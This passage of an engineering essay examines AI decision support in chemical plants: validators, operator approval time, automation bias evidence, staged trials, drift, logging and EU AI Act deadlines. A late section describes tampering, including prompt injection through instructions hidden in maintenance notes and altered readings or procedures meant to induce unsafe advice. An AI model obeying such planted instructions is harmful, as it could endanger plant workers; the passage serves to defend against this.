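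### The cost of rejecting good advice

Rejecting a recommended action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A validator that rejected everything would never approve a dangerous action, but in the acetone study the plant would then have stopped in 18 of 20 scenarios.

Many of the rejections in the study had little to do with danger. The ADMIT rules often rejected a proposal because the record listed procedure steps in the wrong order or cited evidence that was not in the log. The simulation first looked for a complete recovery, so it accepted GPT-5 nano's first proposal only 3% of the time when the model made repeated decisions. Without the option of a partial remedy, the simulation would have withheld much useful advice.

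A simple comparison shows when a validator is worth having. Let g be the share of proposals that are good, r the share of good ones it rejects and c the share of bad ones it catches. B is the benefit lost when it rejects a good proposal, and H is the harm prevented when it catches a bad one. The validator helps if

(1 − g) × c × H > g × r × B

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the AI's proposals are good, and that the validator catches 80% of the bad ones but also rejects 10% of the good ones. The validator helps if the harm from a bad proposal (H) is more than about 1.1 times the benefit of a good one (B). If the AI improves until 99% of its proposals are good, H has to be more than 12 times B. A check that is useful with a weak model can therefore do more harm than good with a strong one, unless the actions it guards against are very harmful.

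The plant should apply stricter checks to actions that could do more harm. A badly completed form should not delay starting a standby pump that is recorded as ready, especially with four minutes left. The software can correct the form and check it again, as Vyas and Mercangöz's software did in the event-driven runs. For venting or adding a reagent, H can include a death, so it is reasonable for the checks to be strict enough to reject some good proposals. The threshold given earlier sets how sure of the diagnosis the operator should be before taking such an action.

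Fixed limits should be checked first because they take almost no time, followed by the admissibility rules. Simulation should come next if there is time to run it and the plant has a model that engineers have compared with its real behaviour. A judge can add comments, but the evidence so far does not justify letting it approve or block an action by itself.

The plant also has to decide what happens when every proposal fails. In the earlier study of a mixing unit, Vyas and colleagues set a time limit, after which a separate safety system takes over. With decision support, the operator takes over and needs to know at once. An operator could take a blank screen to mean that no action is necessary, so the display should state that no recommendation passed the checks and show which check failed and how much time is left.

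## Keeping final control with the operator

A recommendation can pass every check and still be wrong, and the operator is then the last person who can stop it. An "approve" button formally gives the operator that power, but their ability to use it depends on how much time they have, what evidence the screen shows and what happens to people who refuse.

### What the operator needs in order to refuse

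An operator has real control only if they can refuse the AI's advice in practice. They need enough time to judge the advice, evidence that doesn't come from the AI, authority to refuse without penalty, and the skill to run the plant without the AI. The outcome must also be safe if nobody responds to the advice.

Without independent evidence, the operator can judge only whether a diagnosis sounds plausible. If the AI reports a failed pump, the operator can check the current drawn by the pump's motor to help verify the diagnosis, provided the AI did not also use that reading.

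An operator's freedom to refuse advice depends partly on money. In scoring their simulated plant, Vyas and Mercangöz charge $20,000 for each stop, $5,000 for the shutdown and $15,000 for the restart. They made up these figures for the benchmark, but managers of real plants also know roughly what a stop costs. If an operator refuses good advice and the plant trips, everyone sees the loss the next morning, whereas refusing bad advice may prevent an accident without anyone ever knowing. Requiring a written reason for every refusal but none for an approval makes this imbalance worse. It would be fairer to review a sample of both and judge each decision by what the operator knew at the time.

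Unanswered advice should expire. If the software carries out its own recommendation when a countdown ends, it is acting without the operator's approval, however the action is labeled on screen. In most process plants, the safe default is to leave the basic control system and the safety instrumented system running, as the acetone plant's software mostly does when no proposal passes. CISA asks for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to ordinary automation or manual control. Where stopping is dangerous, as in the slurry plant described earlier, engineers have to choose the default for each unit in advance. If the operator doesn't respond, the software should also call a second person while there is still time to act.

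### Seven minutes for a failed pump

An operator may have little time to respond to a failure. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, the reflux pump fails at minute 10, and the plant trips 6.9 minutes later if nobody acts.

The 2.0 minutes for detection come from a separate test, in which the pump stopped at minute 15. They measure the statistical monitor. The plant also has a top-priority alarm for pump failures, and this could reach the operator sooner. Neither figure includes the time the software took to produce its advice, which a real plant has to subtract as well:

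J = T − D − A − C − R

The time left for the operator to judge the advice is J = T − D − A − C − R, where T is the time from fault to trip, D is the time to detect the fault, A is the time the AI takes to produce its advice, C is the time to carry out the action, and R is the time for the action to take effect. With T = 414 seconds and D = 120 seconds, and assuming that the standby pump takes 30 seconds to start (C) and the liquid takes 60 seconds to reach the bottom of the column (R), J is 204 seconds minus A.

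Suppose the operator needs 30 seconds to read the advice and 60 to confirm that the standby pump is fit to run and that nobody is working on it.

| Source of the advice | Average time per decision | Time left to judge | Enough for the 90-second check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, no validator | 8 s | 196 s | Yes |
| GPT-5 nano with rules | 28 s | 176 s | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B with rules | 90 s | 114 s | Yes |
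| GPT-5 nano with simulation | 118 s | 86 s | No, 4 seconds short |
| Qwen3 8B with rules | 219 s | −15 s | No, the advice comes too late to use |

The decision times are averages over all 20 fault scenarios, so some decisions took longer. In the fourth row, the operator must either cut the check short or risk a trip, and many people would cut it short. The approval would then be worth little, because the check protects a fitter working on the standby pump.

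A plant can recover some of this time by letting the operator and the AI work in parallel. The screen can show the pump alarm and the standby pump's maintenance record immediately, and add the AI's diagnosis when it arrives. An operator who recognises the alarm may not need the AI. For a fault this simple, starting the standby pump automatically is better still.

Other faults leave more time. A fault in the pump that draws off the acetone leaves about 12.4 minutes. On the same assumptions, and with detection again taking two minutes, the operator has about seven minutes to judge the advice from GPT-5 nano with simulation, even though that advice is slow to arrive. Engineers should work out J for each decision the AI will advise on. Where J is shorter than the time needed to check the advice, the plant should use fixed logic or rely on the trip, and should not count the operator's approval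 as a safeguard.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Having time does little to help an operator who has forgotten how to diagnose the fault. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators are likely to lose this skill.

She argued that designers often automate because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over calls for more skill than normal running does, because something has gone wrong, but the automation has taken away the daily practice that would have built that skill.

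Bainbridge distinguished several kinds of loss. Manual skill fades, so a formerly expert operator makes clumsy corrections and has to wait to see the effect of each one. Knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall when operators don't use it. Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that some process operators came to work 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has left an AI to monitor the plant may have less than five minutes to get that feel after a reflux pump fails.

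Her argument concerned automatic control, but AI advice extends it to diagnosis. Suppose a plant has 50 dangerous situations a year and five crews, so that each crew works through ten. If the crews simply adopt the AI's diagnosis in nine cases out of ten, each crew diagnoses one fault a year for itself. That one is probably a case the AI could not handle, so the crews practise least and face the hardest cases. (These figures are invented.)

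CISA similarly warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It also lists maintaining human training as a benefit of keeping people in the loop. Operators get this benefit only if they do some of the diagnosis themselves, because approving the AI's answers gives them little practice at it.

Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to supervise a machine that makes better or faster decisions than they do. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it and can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This problem applies strongly to a language model that combines dozens of signals in seconds, which is a reason to require advice that the operator can check with one or two readings.

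Much of Bainbridge's argument rests on reasoning and on observations of operators from more than four decades ago, when control rooms were different. Bainbridge predicted that skill would decline but not how fast. This doesn't mean plants should reject AI, because operators get little practice with rare faults even without it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the most spending on training.

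### How often people follow wrong advice

Even a skilled operator may follow bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, even when other available evidence contradicts it. This bias determines the variable *a* in the accident formula, which is the chance that an operator follows a dangerous error.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both forms of automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students flew a simple flight simulator and had to respond to events on their gauges. Some also had a computer aid that warned of events and told them what to do. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. They responded correctly to 59% of the events the aid missed, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's instruction, students followed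 the aid about 65% of the time.

Professionals do better, but not by enough to make approval a strong safeguard. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%. If every wrong rating had come from following the suggestion, a, the share of wrong suggestions that people follow, would be 0.80 for the least experienced and about 0.55 for the most experienced. The true values are somewhat lower because radiologists also make their own mistakes.

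Other medical studies have found smaller effects. *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), pooled several and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no computer. This figure compares two error rates, so it is not an estimate of *a*, but it shows that the size of the bias depends heavily on the task.

None of these experiments took place in a plant, but together they suggest planning with a between 0.5 and 0.8 until the plant has measured its own operators. In the first example used to set the AI's error rate, the limit on dangerous errors is 0.0002 / a. The limit is 0.0004 when a is 0.5, 0.00025 when a is 0.8, and 0.0002 if operators follow every error (a = 1). Assuming the worst only halves the limit compared with a = 0.5, so it is a reasonable way to avoid having to defend an optimistic guess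 about human behaviour.

Operators may follow a larger share of the AI's errors as it becomes more reliable. Those who catch it in a mistake every week will check its advice, but those who have seen a hundred correct recommendations may stop checking. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better model cuts the dangerous error rate from 0.004 to 0.0004, but operators who used to follow 30% of its errors now follow 90%. The share of decisions that go wrong because of the AI then falls from 0.0012 to 0.00036, which is only about a threefold reduction even though the model's error rate fell tenfold.

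Time pressure probably raises *a* as well, since checking is the easiest step to skip. If so, a company that measures *a* with calm operators in a training room will underestimate it for a real emergency.

### Experiments in a simulated control room

A group at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, with partners in Ireland, Austria and Denmark, tested AI advice on people running a simulated chemical plant. The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms, and some of the alarms that sound are irrelevant. In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank fails. In the second, the tank loses its main nitrogen supply. In the third, a temperature controller fails, and the participant has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while someone repairs the fault on site.

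*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 92 participants in four groups. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and each participant had an hour of training, then an hour of scenarios.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | On paper | No |
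| 2 | Ranked by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Ranked by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked by priority | On screen | Yes |

The AI was a network of probabilities, not a language model. It was built from physical equations and expert knowledge, and it detected readings that contradicted each other. For example, the automatic control should have kept the nitrogen flow near 4 cubic metres an hour, so the network inferred a fault if the flow was low. It then projected the plant's state up to ten minutes ahead and recommended the actions with the best expected outcome, counting a tank explosion as a loss of about $1 million. When the network recommended a range, a second, trained program narrowed it to one value. In the first scenario, the network recommended a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program selected 5.6. If that value had fallen outside the range, the participant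 would have seen the range instead.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared the awareness of 25 participants who had the AI with that of 23 who did not. During each scenario, they asked participants what was happening and what would happen next. Participants with the AI scored significantly lower overall and on two of the three parts of this measure. When participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, the groups did not differ significantly. The AI users apparently did not notice that they knew less about the plant, so a plant can't rely on operators' own ratings to detect a loss of awareness.

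Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the AI can reduce cognitive workload, but only one of their seven workload measures, frustration, was significantly lower with the AI (p = 0.02). They found no significant difference in the overall score or in mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort or self-rated performance. With that many measures tested, a difference of this strength could easily be chance.

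They also conclude that the AI can improve performance. They mainly measured speed, such as how soon participants switched the nitrogen valve to manual, set it correctly and cleared the alarm. Faster responses are valuable when a trip is minutes away. But none of the scenarios included deliberately dangerous advice, so the experiment can't show how often participants would have followed it.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) add smartwatch and eye-tracking data for 47 participants. They report increased awareness in the abstract, but warn in the introduction that awareness may decrease and that operators may over-rely on the support. In the other analysis, answers to questions asked during the task support the warning. All three papers use the same simulator and scenarios, and their participants probably overlap,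 so they count as roughly one experiment.

Amazu and colleagues report that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure in full. Operators who use the AI this way would rely on it most when they have the least time to check its suggestions. Some participants who followed the procedures and the AI at the same time thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Others did not notice the AI's suggestions or skipped crucial steps in them.

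Ordinary design faults also mattered. One participant shut the plant down by accident because the emergency button and the button that closed a window were both blue. Group 1, which had unranked alarms, reacted more slowly than the other groups and sometimes started with the wrong procedure. Ranking alarms is cheaper than installing an AI, so a plant that hasn't ranked its alarms should do that first.

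An earlier experiment on nuclear plant procedures gave a more favourable result. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, Hsieh and colleagues (2012) found that a support system cut errors and decision time by 25% each among 32 graduate students. They did not measure awareness, so a similar loss of awareness may have gone unnoticed. Students with an hour's training may also behave quite differently from operators who have run one unit for twenty years.

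### Screens that keep people thinking

Designers have proposed several ways for AI to advise operators without replacing their judgement. Most tests of these methods were in medicine or with online volunteers, and few were in plants.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI, and some had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals, and some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it or ask for it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) added explanations to AI answers on reading and reasoning tasks. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) showed people the AI's confidence as they estimated strangers'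 incomes.

| Design | Finding | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Own diagnosis first | Readers agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong (Fogliato and colleagues) | Veterinary medicine |
| Forced pause, first answer or request | People followed wrong advice less often, but disliked the designs that worked best (Buçinca and colleagues) | Online food choices |
| Several possible causes | A true fault was always in the top three but not always first (Vyas and Mercangöz) | Simulated plant without human operators |
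| Reasons against as well as for | The diagnosing model had to give both, with no test on people (Vyas and Mercangöz) | Simulated plant without human operators |
| Stated confidence | Trust matched the AI's reliability better, but joint decisions did not improve (Zhang and colleagues) | Online income estimates |
| Explanations | People accepted the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong (Bansal and colleagues) | Online reading and reasoning tasks |

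The strongest case is for asking operators for their own diagnosis first. This gives them the practice that Bainbridge feared they would lose, and it records what they thought before the AI could influence them. But the radiologists who answered first also rejected more good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, so a plant that uses this design should automatically call in a second person for such disagreements.

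The method also takes time. An operator with three hours before a limit can easily spend two minutes on a diagnosis, but for the reflux pump, a forced 30-second pause would take about a third of the 86 seconds left with the slower advice. Plants should reserve pauses for irreversible actions, such as venting a reactor or adding a reagent, and leave them out where delay is the greater danger.

Explanations are the weakest of these options as a safeguard, although suppliers often advertise them. A fluent explanation makes wrong advice more convincing. CISA recommends that operators request explanations but leaves open whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants. An explanation is more useful if it names a reading that would prove it wrong. For example, an operator can check the explanation "The condenser has lost cooling; if so, little heat will be reaching the returning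 water."

Listing several possible causes is promising for a similar reason, since the operator can look for evidence that distinguishes them. However, participants in Amazu and colleagues' study were confused, which suggests that showing two sets of instructions side by side can do harm. If the AI's advice differs from the written procedure, the screen should mark the step where they differ and explain why, so the operator doesn't have to discover the conflict during an emergency.

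### Does a person have to approve?

Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners strongly advises against leaving safety decisions to language models and recommends limits on AI that controls a plant without a human in the loop. The agencies cite practical risks and also argue that humans are ultimately responsible for safety.

Alhazmi uses his simulation to dispute the idea that language models are too erratic to act above a plant's control loops. He argues that a short list of permitted actions limits the harm from a wrong decision, while the safety instrumented system stays in place underneath. He does not claim a formal guarantee or a safety integrity level.

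The two positions are closer than they sound, because CISA asks for limits, not a ban, and Alhazmi leaves the trips unchanged. They differ on whether changing a plant's targets during an emergency is a safety decision. Alhazmi treats it as an attempt to keep production going, because the trip provides the safety. But a trip can fail, and every bad target change that triggers it is another occasion on which it could fail. If only the trip can prevent a mistake from killing someone, a decision that makes it act more often is a safety decision.

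Alhazmi's three trips are strong evidence for CISA's side, because the validator had accepted every action that led to them. The model could also have chosen an orderly shutdown, but it never did in any run. An operator watching the levels drift for hours might have stopped the plant. Alhazmi himself says an operator's familiarity with a plant is most valuable when the plant departs from the simulator's model.

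Alhazmi's best reply is that CISA treats a person in the loop as a safeguard without measuring how many errors the person catches. At Texas City and Milford Haven, people had full control and kept their plants running when they should have stopped them. A model doesn't get tired, and it can test an action on a simulator before taking it.

A different objection applies to both sides. If operators approve nearly everything, approval is a formality that adds delay and moves the blame to the operator. Whether it still improves safety depends on the delay. With e and a as in the accident formula, suppose that waiting for approval makes a share d of the good recommendations arrive too late. If a late action does as much harm as a wrong one, approval helps only when

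d < (1 − a) × e / (1 − e)

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time (e = 0.05) and operators approve 65% of its wrong recommendations (a = 0.65), requiring approval helps if it spoils fewer than 1.8% of the good ones. If the AI is wrong only 0.4% of the time, the limit drops to 0.14%. As the AI improves, approval becomes harder to justify in emergencies where seconds count. When there is plenty of time, approval spoils almost no good recommendations (d is close to zero), so even an inattentive operator who catches one error in five makes the plant safer.

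Most of Alhazmi's emergencies developed slowly. The one he describes most fully left about three hours between the alarm and the trip. The model took about four actions per emergency over 48 hours. An operator could have reviewed each action without endangering the plant, so these results give little reason to remove the operator. A reflux pump failure leaves too little time for careful approval, but a fixed rule that starts the standby pump is faster and easier to test than a language model.

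This leaves a case for letting a language model act alone only when events are too fast for a person and too varied for a fixed rule. Nobody has shown that current models are safe enough to do this, and the trip is the better default. An exception could be small, reversible changes to targets, once a plant has long records of good advice from the AI and provided that the operator can see each change and switch the AI off.

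A plant can also test whether operator approval is just a formality by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and counting how many the operators approve. If they approve 80% of them, the company should treat approval as a weak check and strengthen the automatic trip behind it. Approval may still be useful, because an operator who has been following the AI's actions is better prepared to take over when it fails than one who only learns of them at that point.

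Abbas and colleagues suggest a middle course in which the software also monitors the operator. Their model used plant data and participants' actions to predict how participants would perform, with 95.8% accuracy. They propose that a future version could take over, or ask permission to, when it predicts that the operator will fail. But the model was still wrong about once in every 24 predictions, and it was tested on three faults in one simulator. A system that takes control from a competent operator during an emergency could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Using the prediction to call a colleague would be much less risky.

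The dispute is milder in machining because an engineer can usually review a correction before the machine starts cutting. Approval then delays production by only minutes, and the engineer has time to work out the cause of the error before looking at the AI's answer. The danger is that approval becomes routine, because someone who approves 500 tool corrections a year, nearly all of them right, has little reason to look closely at the next one.

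## Approving the system and keeping it safe in use

People may check the AI's advice less closely once approving it becomes routine, and a test before installation would not reveal this. Other faults appear later, when someone replaces a sensor or the supplier updates the model. A plant should therefore expand the AI's role in steps and keep testing it after approval.

### Five stages of a trial

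The company should first decide whether it needs AI. CISA recommends comparing AI with established technology and gives a fictional assessment of software that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and the only risk it lists is that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, so a plant that copies this assessment should add a limit on dangerous errors.

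CISA advises companies to try an AI system first on test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. It sets no conditions for moving from one step to the next. The conditions in the table are suggestions based on the error rates and operator studies described earlier.

| Stage | Entry condition | Measure | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Engineers have written down which answers would be dangerous | Dangerous answers and decisive facts left out | A dangerous answer that engineers cannot explain |
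| Simulator, with operators | The AI has passed the replay | Each type of error, and how often operators follow planted wrong advice | Too many dangerous errors, or operators do worse with the AI than without it |
| Shadow running | The AI has met its error limit on the simulator | Delay, messages per shift and disagreements with operators | The AI misses a hazard that operators caught, or would overload them with messages |
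| Advice on reversible actions | Shadow running has included a startup and a shutdown, and crews have practised without the AI | Dangerous errors, refusals and trips | An operator follows a dangerous error, or the AI makes two in a year |
| Wider advice | A year of reversible advice within the limits, and a second person on every shift | The same, counted separately for each action | Any dangerous error on an irreversible action |

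Stopping means going back at least one stage until engineers have found and corrected the cause. Bypassing an interlock is not allowed at any stage.

Testing the system by replaying past incidents costs little but is easy to get wrong. A language model may have read about the Texas City explosion during its training, so a correct answer about that accident is weak evidence that it could handle a new one. The plant's own unpublished incidents make better tests. Engineers have to remove anything that staff wrote afterwards, such as a corrected log entry, and supply the readings in the order they arrived.

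In both replay and shadow running, the plant data reflect the operators' decisions, so nobody sees what the AI's advice would have done. If the AI recommended cutting the feed and the operator restored the column by starting a pump, the AI may still have been right. Engineers can test its advice on a simulator, starting from the same plant conditions. They can also ask two colleagues to judge both actions without knowing which came from the AI.

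At a plant that has 50 dangerous situations a year, six months of shadow running would cover only about 25, far too few to establish an error rate. Shadow running is still worth doing because it shows whether live data reaches the AI in time and how many messages the AI would send. It cannot show how persuasive the advice is, since no operator sees it.

The rule about two errors in a year comes from a calculation. Suppose the plant accepts a dangerous error rate of 0.004 and makes 50 relevant decisions a year. An AI exactly at that limit would make at least one dangerous error in 18% of years, but two or more in fewer than 2%. A second error in the same year is therefore strong evidence that the AI's error rate is above the limit. An AI with a true rate of 0.05 would make two or more errors in 72% of years, so the rule would usually catch it in the first year.

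### Treating the AI as new equipment

In a hazard study, engineers and operators ask what would happen if each part of a plant did something unintended, such as passing too much flow or none. They can also ask what would happen if the AI's advice were wrong, late, missing or persuasive. CISA warns that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and wants plants to cover these failures in their safety procedures.

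For the failed reflux pump, the study might produce these entries:

| Advice | Possible cause | What could follow | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The maintenance record lists the standby pump as ready, but fitters have opened it | The operator starts it and solvent sprays over them | Fitters lock off the pump's power before they open it |
| Late | The supplier's server is slow | The operator waits for advice until the plant trips | Fixed logic starts the standby pump |
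| Missing | The network link has failed | The operator takes silence to mean that all is well | The alarm works without the AI, and the screen shows that the AI is unavailable |
| Persuasive | A fluent explanation supports a false diagnosis | The operator gives up a correct diagnosis, and a colleague who reads the same explanation agrees | The colleague checks a reading that the AI did not use |

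Unlike faulty ordinary equipment, such as a stuck gauge, an AI system can give operators persuasive reasons to believe its errors. In the accident formula, persuasive advice pushes *a*, the chance that the operator follows a dangerous error, towards 1.

A language model can recommend almost anything, unlike a valve, which can fail in only a few ways. This is another reason to limit the AI to a closed list of actions. At the acetone plant, asking the four questions about each of the five kinds of command gives 20 combinations, which a team could cover in a day or two. The team should add new entries before each stage that widens the AI's role.

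It should also look for events that disable the AI and upset the plant at the same time, such as a power failure that stops both a pump and the AI's server.

### Changes that need a new approval

Process plants already have rules for reviewing changes. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety management standard requires plants with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for managing changes to equipment, technology and operating procedures. Replacements that meet the original specification are exempt.

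That exemption is less safe with a trained model. In the earlier example of a valve and a flow meter, the average was 0.05 for Q, the score for readings that do not fit together. Suppose a technician replaces the meter with one of the same type that reads half a standard deviation higher. The difference will hardly affect the control loop, but it raises the average Q to 0.05 + 0.5²/2, or 0.175, so the monitor may start reporting faults in a healthy plant.

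| Change | Risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor replaced by one of the same type and range | A new constant error | Compare its readings with the model's normal pattern |
| Sensor with a different type, range or position | Learned relations no longer hold | Retest the affected diagnoses and renew approval |
| Feedstock or product grade outside the training data | False alarms or missed faults | Return to shadow running on that unit, then renew approval |
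| Procedure revised | The AI cites the old version | Replace the document and test retrieval; renew approval if permitted actions change |
| Trip or alarm setting changed | Wrong margins and times | Update the AI's list before the new setting takes effect |
| Supplier updates the model, or staff change its standing instructions | Any answer may change | Full retest, shadow running and renewed approval |
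| New action added to the permitted list | New hazards | Hazard study, retest and renewed approval |
| Smaller crew | No second person, or less time for checks | Recalculate the time available and renew approval |

Model updates need the strictest controls because a supplier can change a hosted model without any action by the plant. The contract should fix the version, require notice of any change and let the plant keep the old version until it has tested the new one. CISA also wants suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. It advises companies to ask whether the software can run on site without a permanent internet connection, and to secure the right to switch AI features off.

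CISA advises updating models continuously with new plant data, but a model that changed every week would never have a tested version. A plant can collect data continuously and still release updates only once or twice a year.

Automatic retraining can also teach the model that a fault is normal. Suppose a heat exchanger fouls and loses 1% of its remaining capacity each week. After a year it has lost 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. But if the model is retrained every week on the latest data, the capacity never changes by more than 1% between retrainings. Engineers should keep a fixed set of reference data from when the equipment was known to be clean, and check each new version of the model against it.

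### Noticing drift

A change that makes the AI less accurate may go unreported. A gradual loss of accuracy, called drift, is hard to detect from the AI's advice alone because dangerous situations are rare. Suppose reviewers check 50 decisions a year and normally find the AI wrong in 10% of them, then a change in the feed doubles the error rate to 20%. If the plant investigates whenever it counts at least nine errors in a year, it will miss the doubling 31% of the time. It will also investigate needlessly in about 6% of normal years.

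Monitoring the data going into the AI gives a faster warning. A monitor like the one in the acetone plant takes 2,880 snapshots a day, so a lasting rise in the average Q could show within a day or so. CISA recommends similar statistical checks on the AI's outputs, with thresholds for returning to ordinary automation if performance falls too far. A shift in the data is a reason to retest the AI, though it doesn't prove that the advice has become worse.

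### Logs and near misses

After a bad recommendation, an investigator needs to know what the operator saw. CISA asks companies to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to record its actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. For decision support, the log should also include the model version, the revision of each document the software retrieved, the result of each check, and the operator's response.

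Running the model again cannot replace this record, because the model may give a different answer and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since the acetone plant's 42 signals, saved every 30 seconds at eight bytes each, take up about 1 megabyte a day.

Regularly reviewing near misses makes far better use of the log than waiting for accidents. If *a* is 0.5 in the accident formula and the trip fails one time in 100, about 200 dangerous errors occur for every accident. Operators follow 100 of these errors, and the trip stops 99 of those 100. An AI that makes dangerous errors in 5% of 50 yearly decisions would make about five such errors in two years and cause one accident in 80 years.

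Reviewers should count a trip that followed AI advice as a near miss, even though the plant stopped safely. Cases where the AI gave no warning during a real hazard are easier to overlook because they leave no recommendation to examine. To find them, reviewers have to start from the alarm and trip records and check what the AI was showing at the time. The legal commentary in National Law Review advises employers to invite reports of AI failures and protect anyone who makes one. That protection should cover an operator who admits following bad advice.

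### Drills and fallback

OSHA's process safety standard requires refresher training for operators at least every three years. That is not often enough for skills people may lose by relying on AI. In the earlier example, each crew diagnosed one fault a year on its own. A monthly simulator session with the AI switched off would give each crew 12 more a year.

These drills can also measure how fast operators' skills fade. If a crew took four minutes to diagnose a blocked vent without the AI last year and takes seven now, the plant can schedule more practice or require operators to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. CISA adds that staff need to know what to do when the AI's output is invalid, so some drills should include an AI that is running but gives wrong answers.

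The fallback can simply be the alarms, the written procedures, the basic control system and the safety instrumented system, all of which must work without the AI's server or network. Operators need access to the current procedures when the AI's search tool is down, and a paper copy in the control room is a reasonable precaution.

An AI service that works 99% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. If outages and emergencies were unrelated, a plant with 50 emergencies a year would have one during an outage about every two years. In practice they often share a cause, such as a power failure, so crews should expect to lose the AI during emergencies more often than that. If they cannot handle an emergency in time without it, the plant has come to depend on software that nobody approved for that role. It should then restore the crew's skill, add automatic protection or make such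 emergencies less frequent.

### Tampering with data and documents

An attacker could also try to make the AI give wrong advice. Altered readings could lead it to diagnose a fault that doesn't exist or miss a real one, and a false limit inserted into a procedure could lead it to recommend an unsafe target. An attacker could also write instructions in a maintenance note that a language model may then follow, which is called prompt injection.

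The AI's connection can also be a hazard if it gives an intruder a path to the plant's controls. CISA prefers that plants push data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back in. Where data has to reach the company's business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer through a storage area that staff can audit. An intruder who took over the AI could then read plant data and show false advice, but could not send a command to a valve.

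One-way transfer suits decision support well because the advice appears on a separate screen and the operator enters any action in the control system by hand. Software that acts after approval needs a connection back into the control system to send its command, so moving from recommending to acting adds a security risk as well as a safety risk.

The one-way link doesn't protect the AI from false readings at the source or altered documents. A plant can guard against these by restricting who may edit procedures and recording each change. Operators should compare important readings with the original instruments, because the AI's screen would show the altered value. The fixed list of permitted actions also limits what a hidden instruction can achieve. Exported data also needs protection, since piping diagrams and trip settings would help someone plan an attack. CISA advises against sharing sensitive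 data with models that outside companies host.

### European law at the end of 2026

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. They include risk management, logging, human oversight and testing for accuracy. An AI system in a plant can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an independent assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk if it has a use that the Act lists, such as serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

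The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

| AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products other than machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
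| Safety components of machinery | 2 August 2027 | Separate requirements under the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose, as the supplier defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control is excluded. Software whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, even if the supplier calls it assistance.

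ACG's recommended settings for its machines would probably fall outside the definition. An adviser for reactor emergencies is harder to classify. The stronger argument is that it is a safety component, because bad advice can lead an operator to cause a hazard, though a supplier could argue that it only assists the operator and that the trip provides the safety. Even if it is one, software that a refinery buys separately may not be part of a regulated product or have a listed use, in which case the high-risk duties would not apply. The plant would still have a general duty to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus does not require any particular level.

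For systems already on the market, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant design change. If a company installs an adviser in 2027 and replaces its language model in 2029, the replacement could therefore bring the adviser under the full rules.

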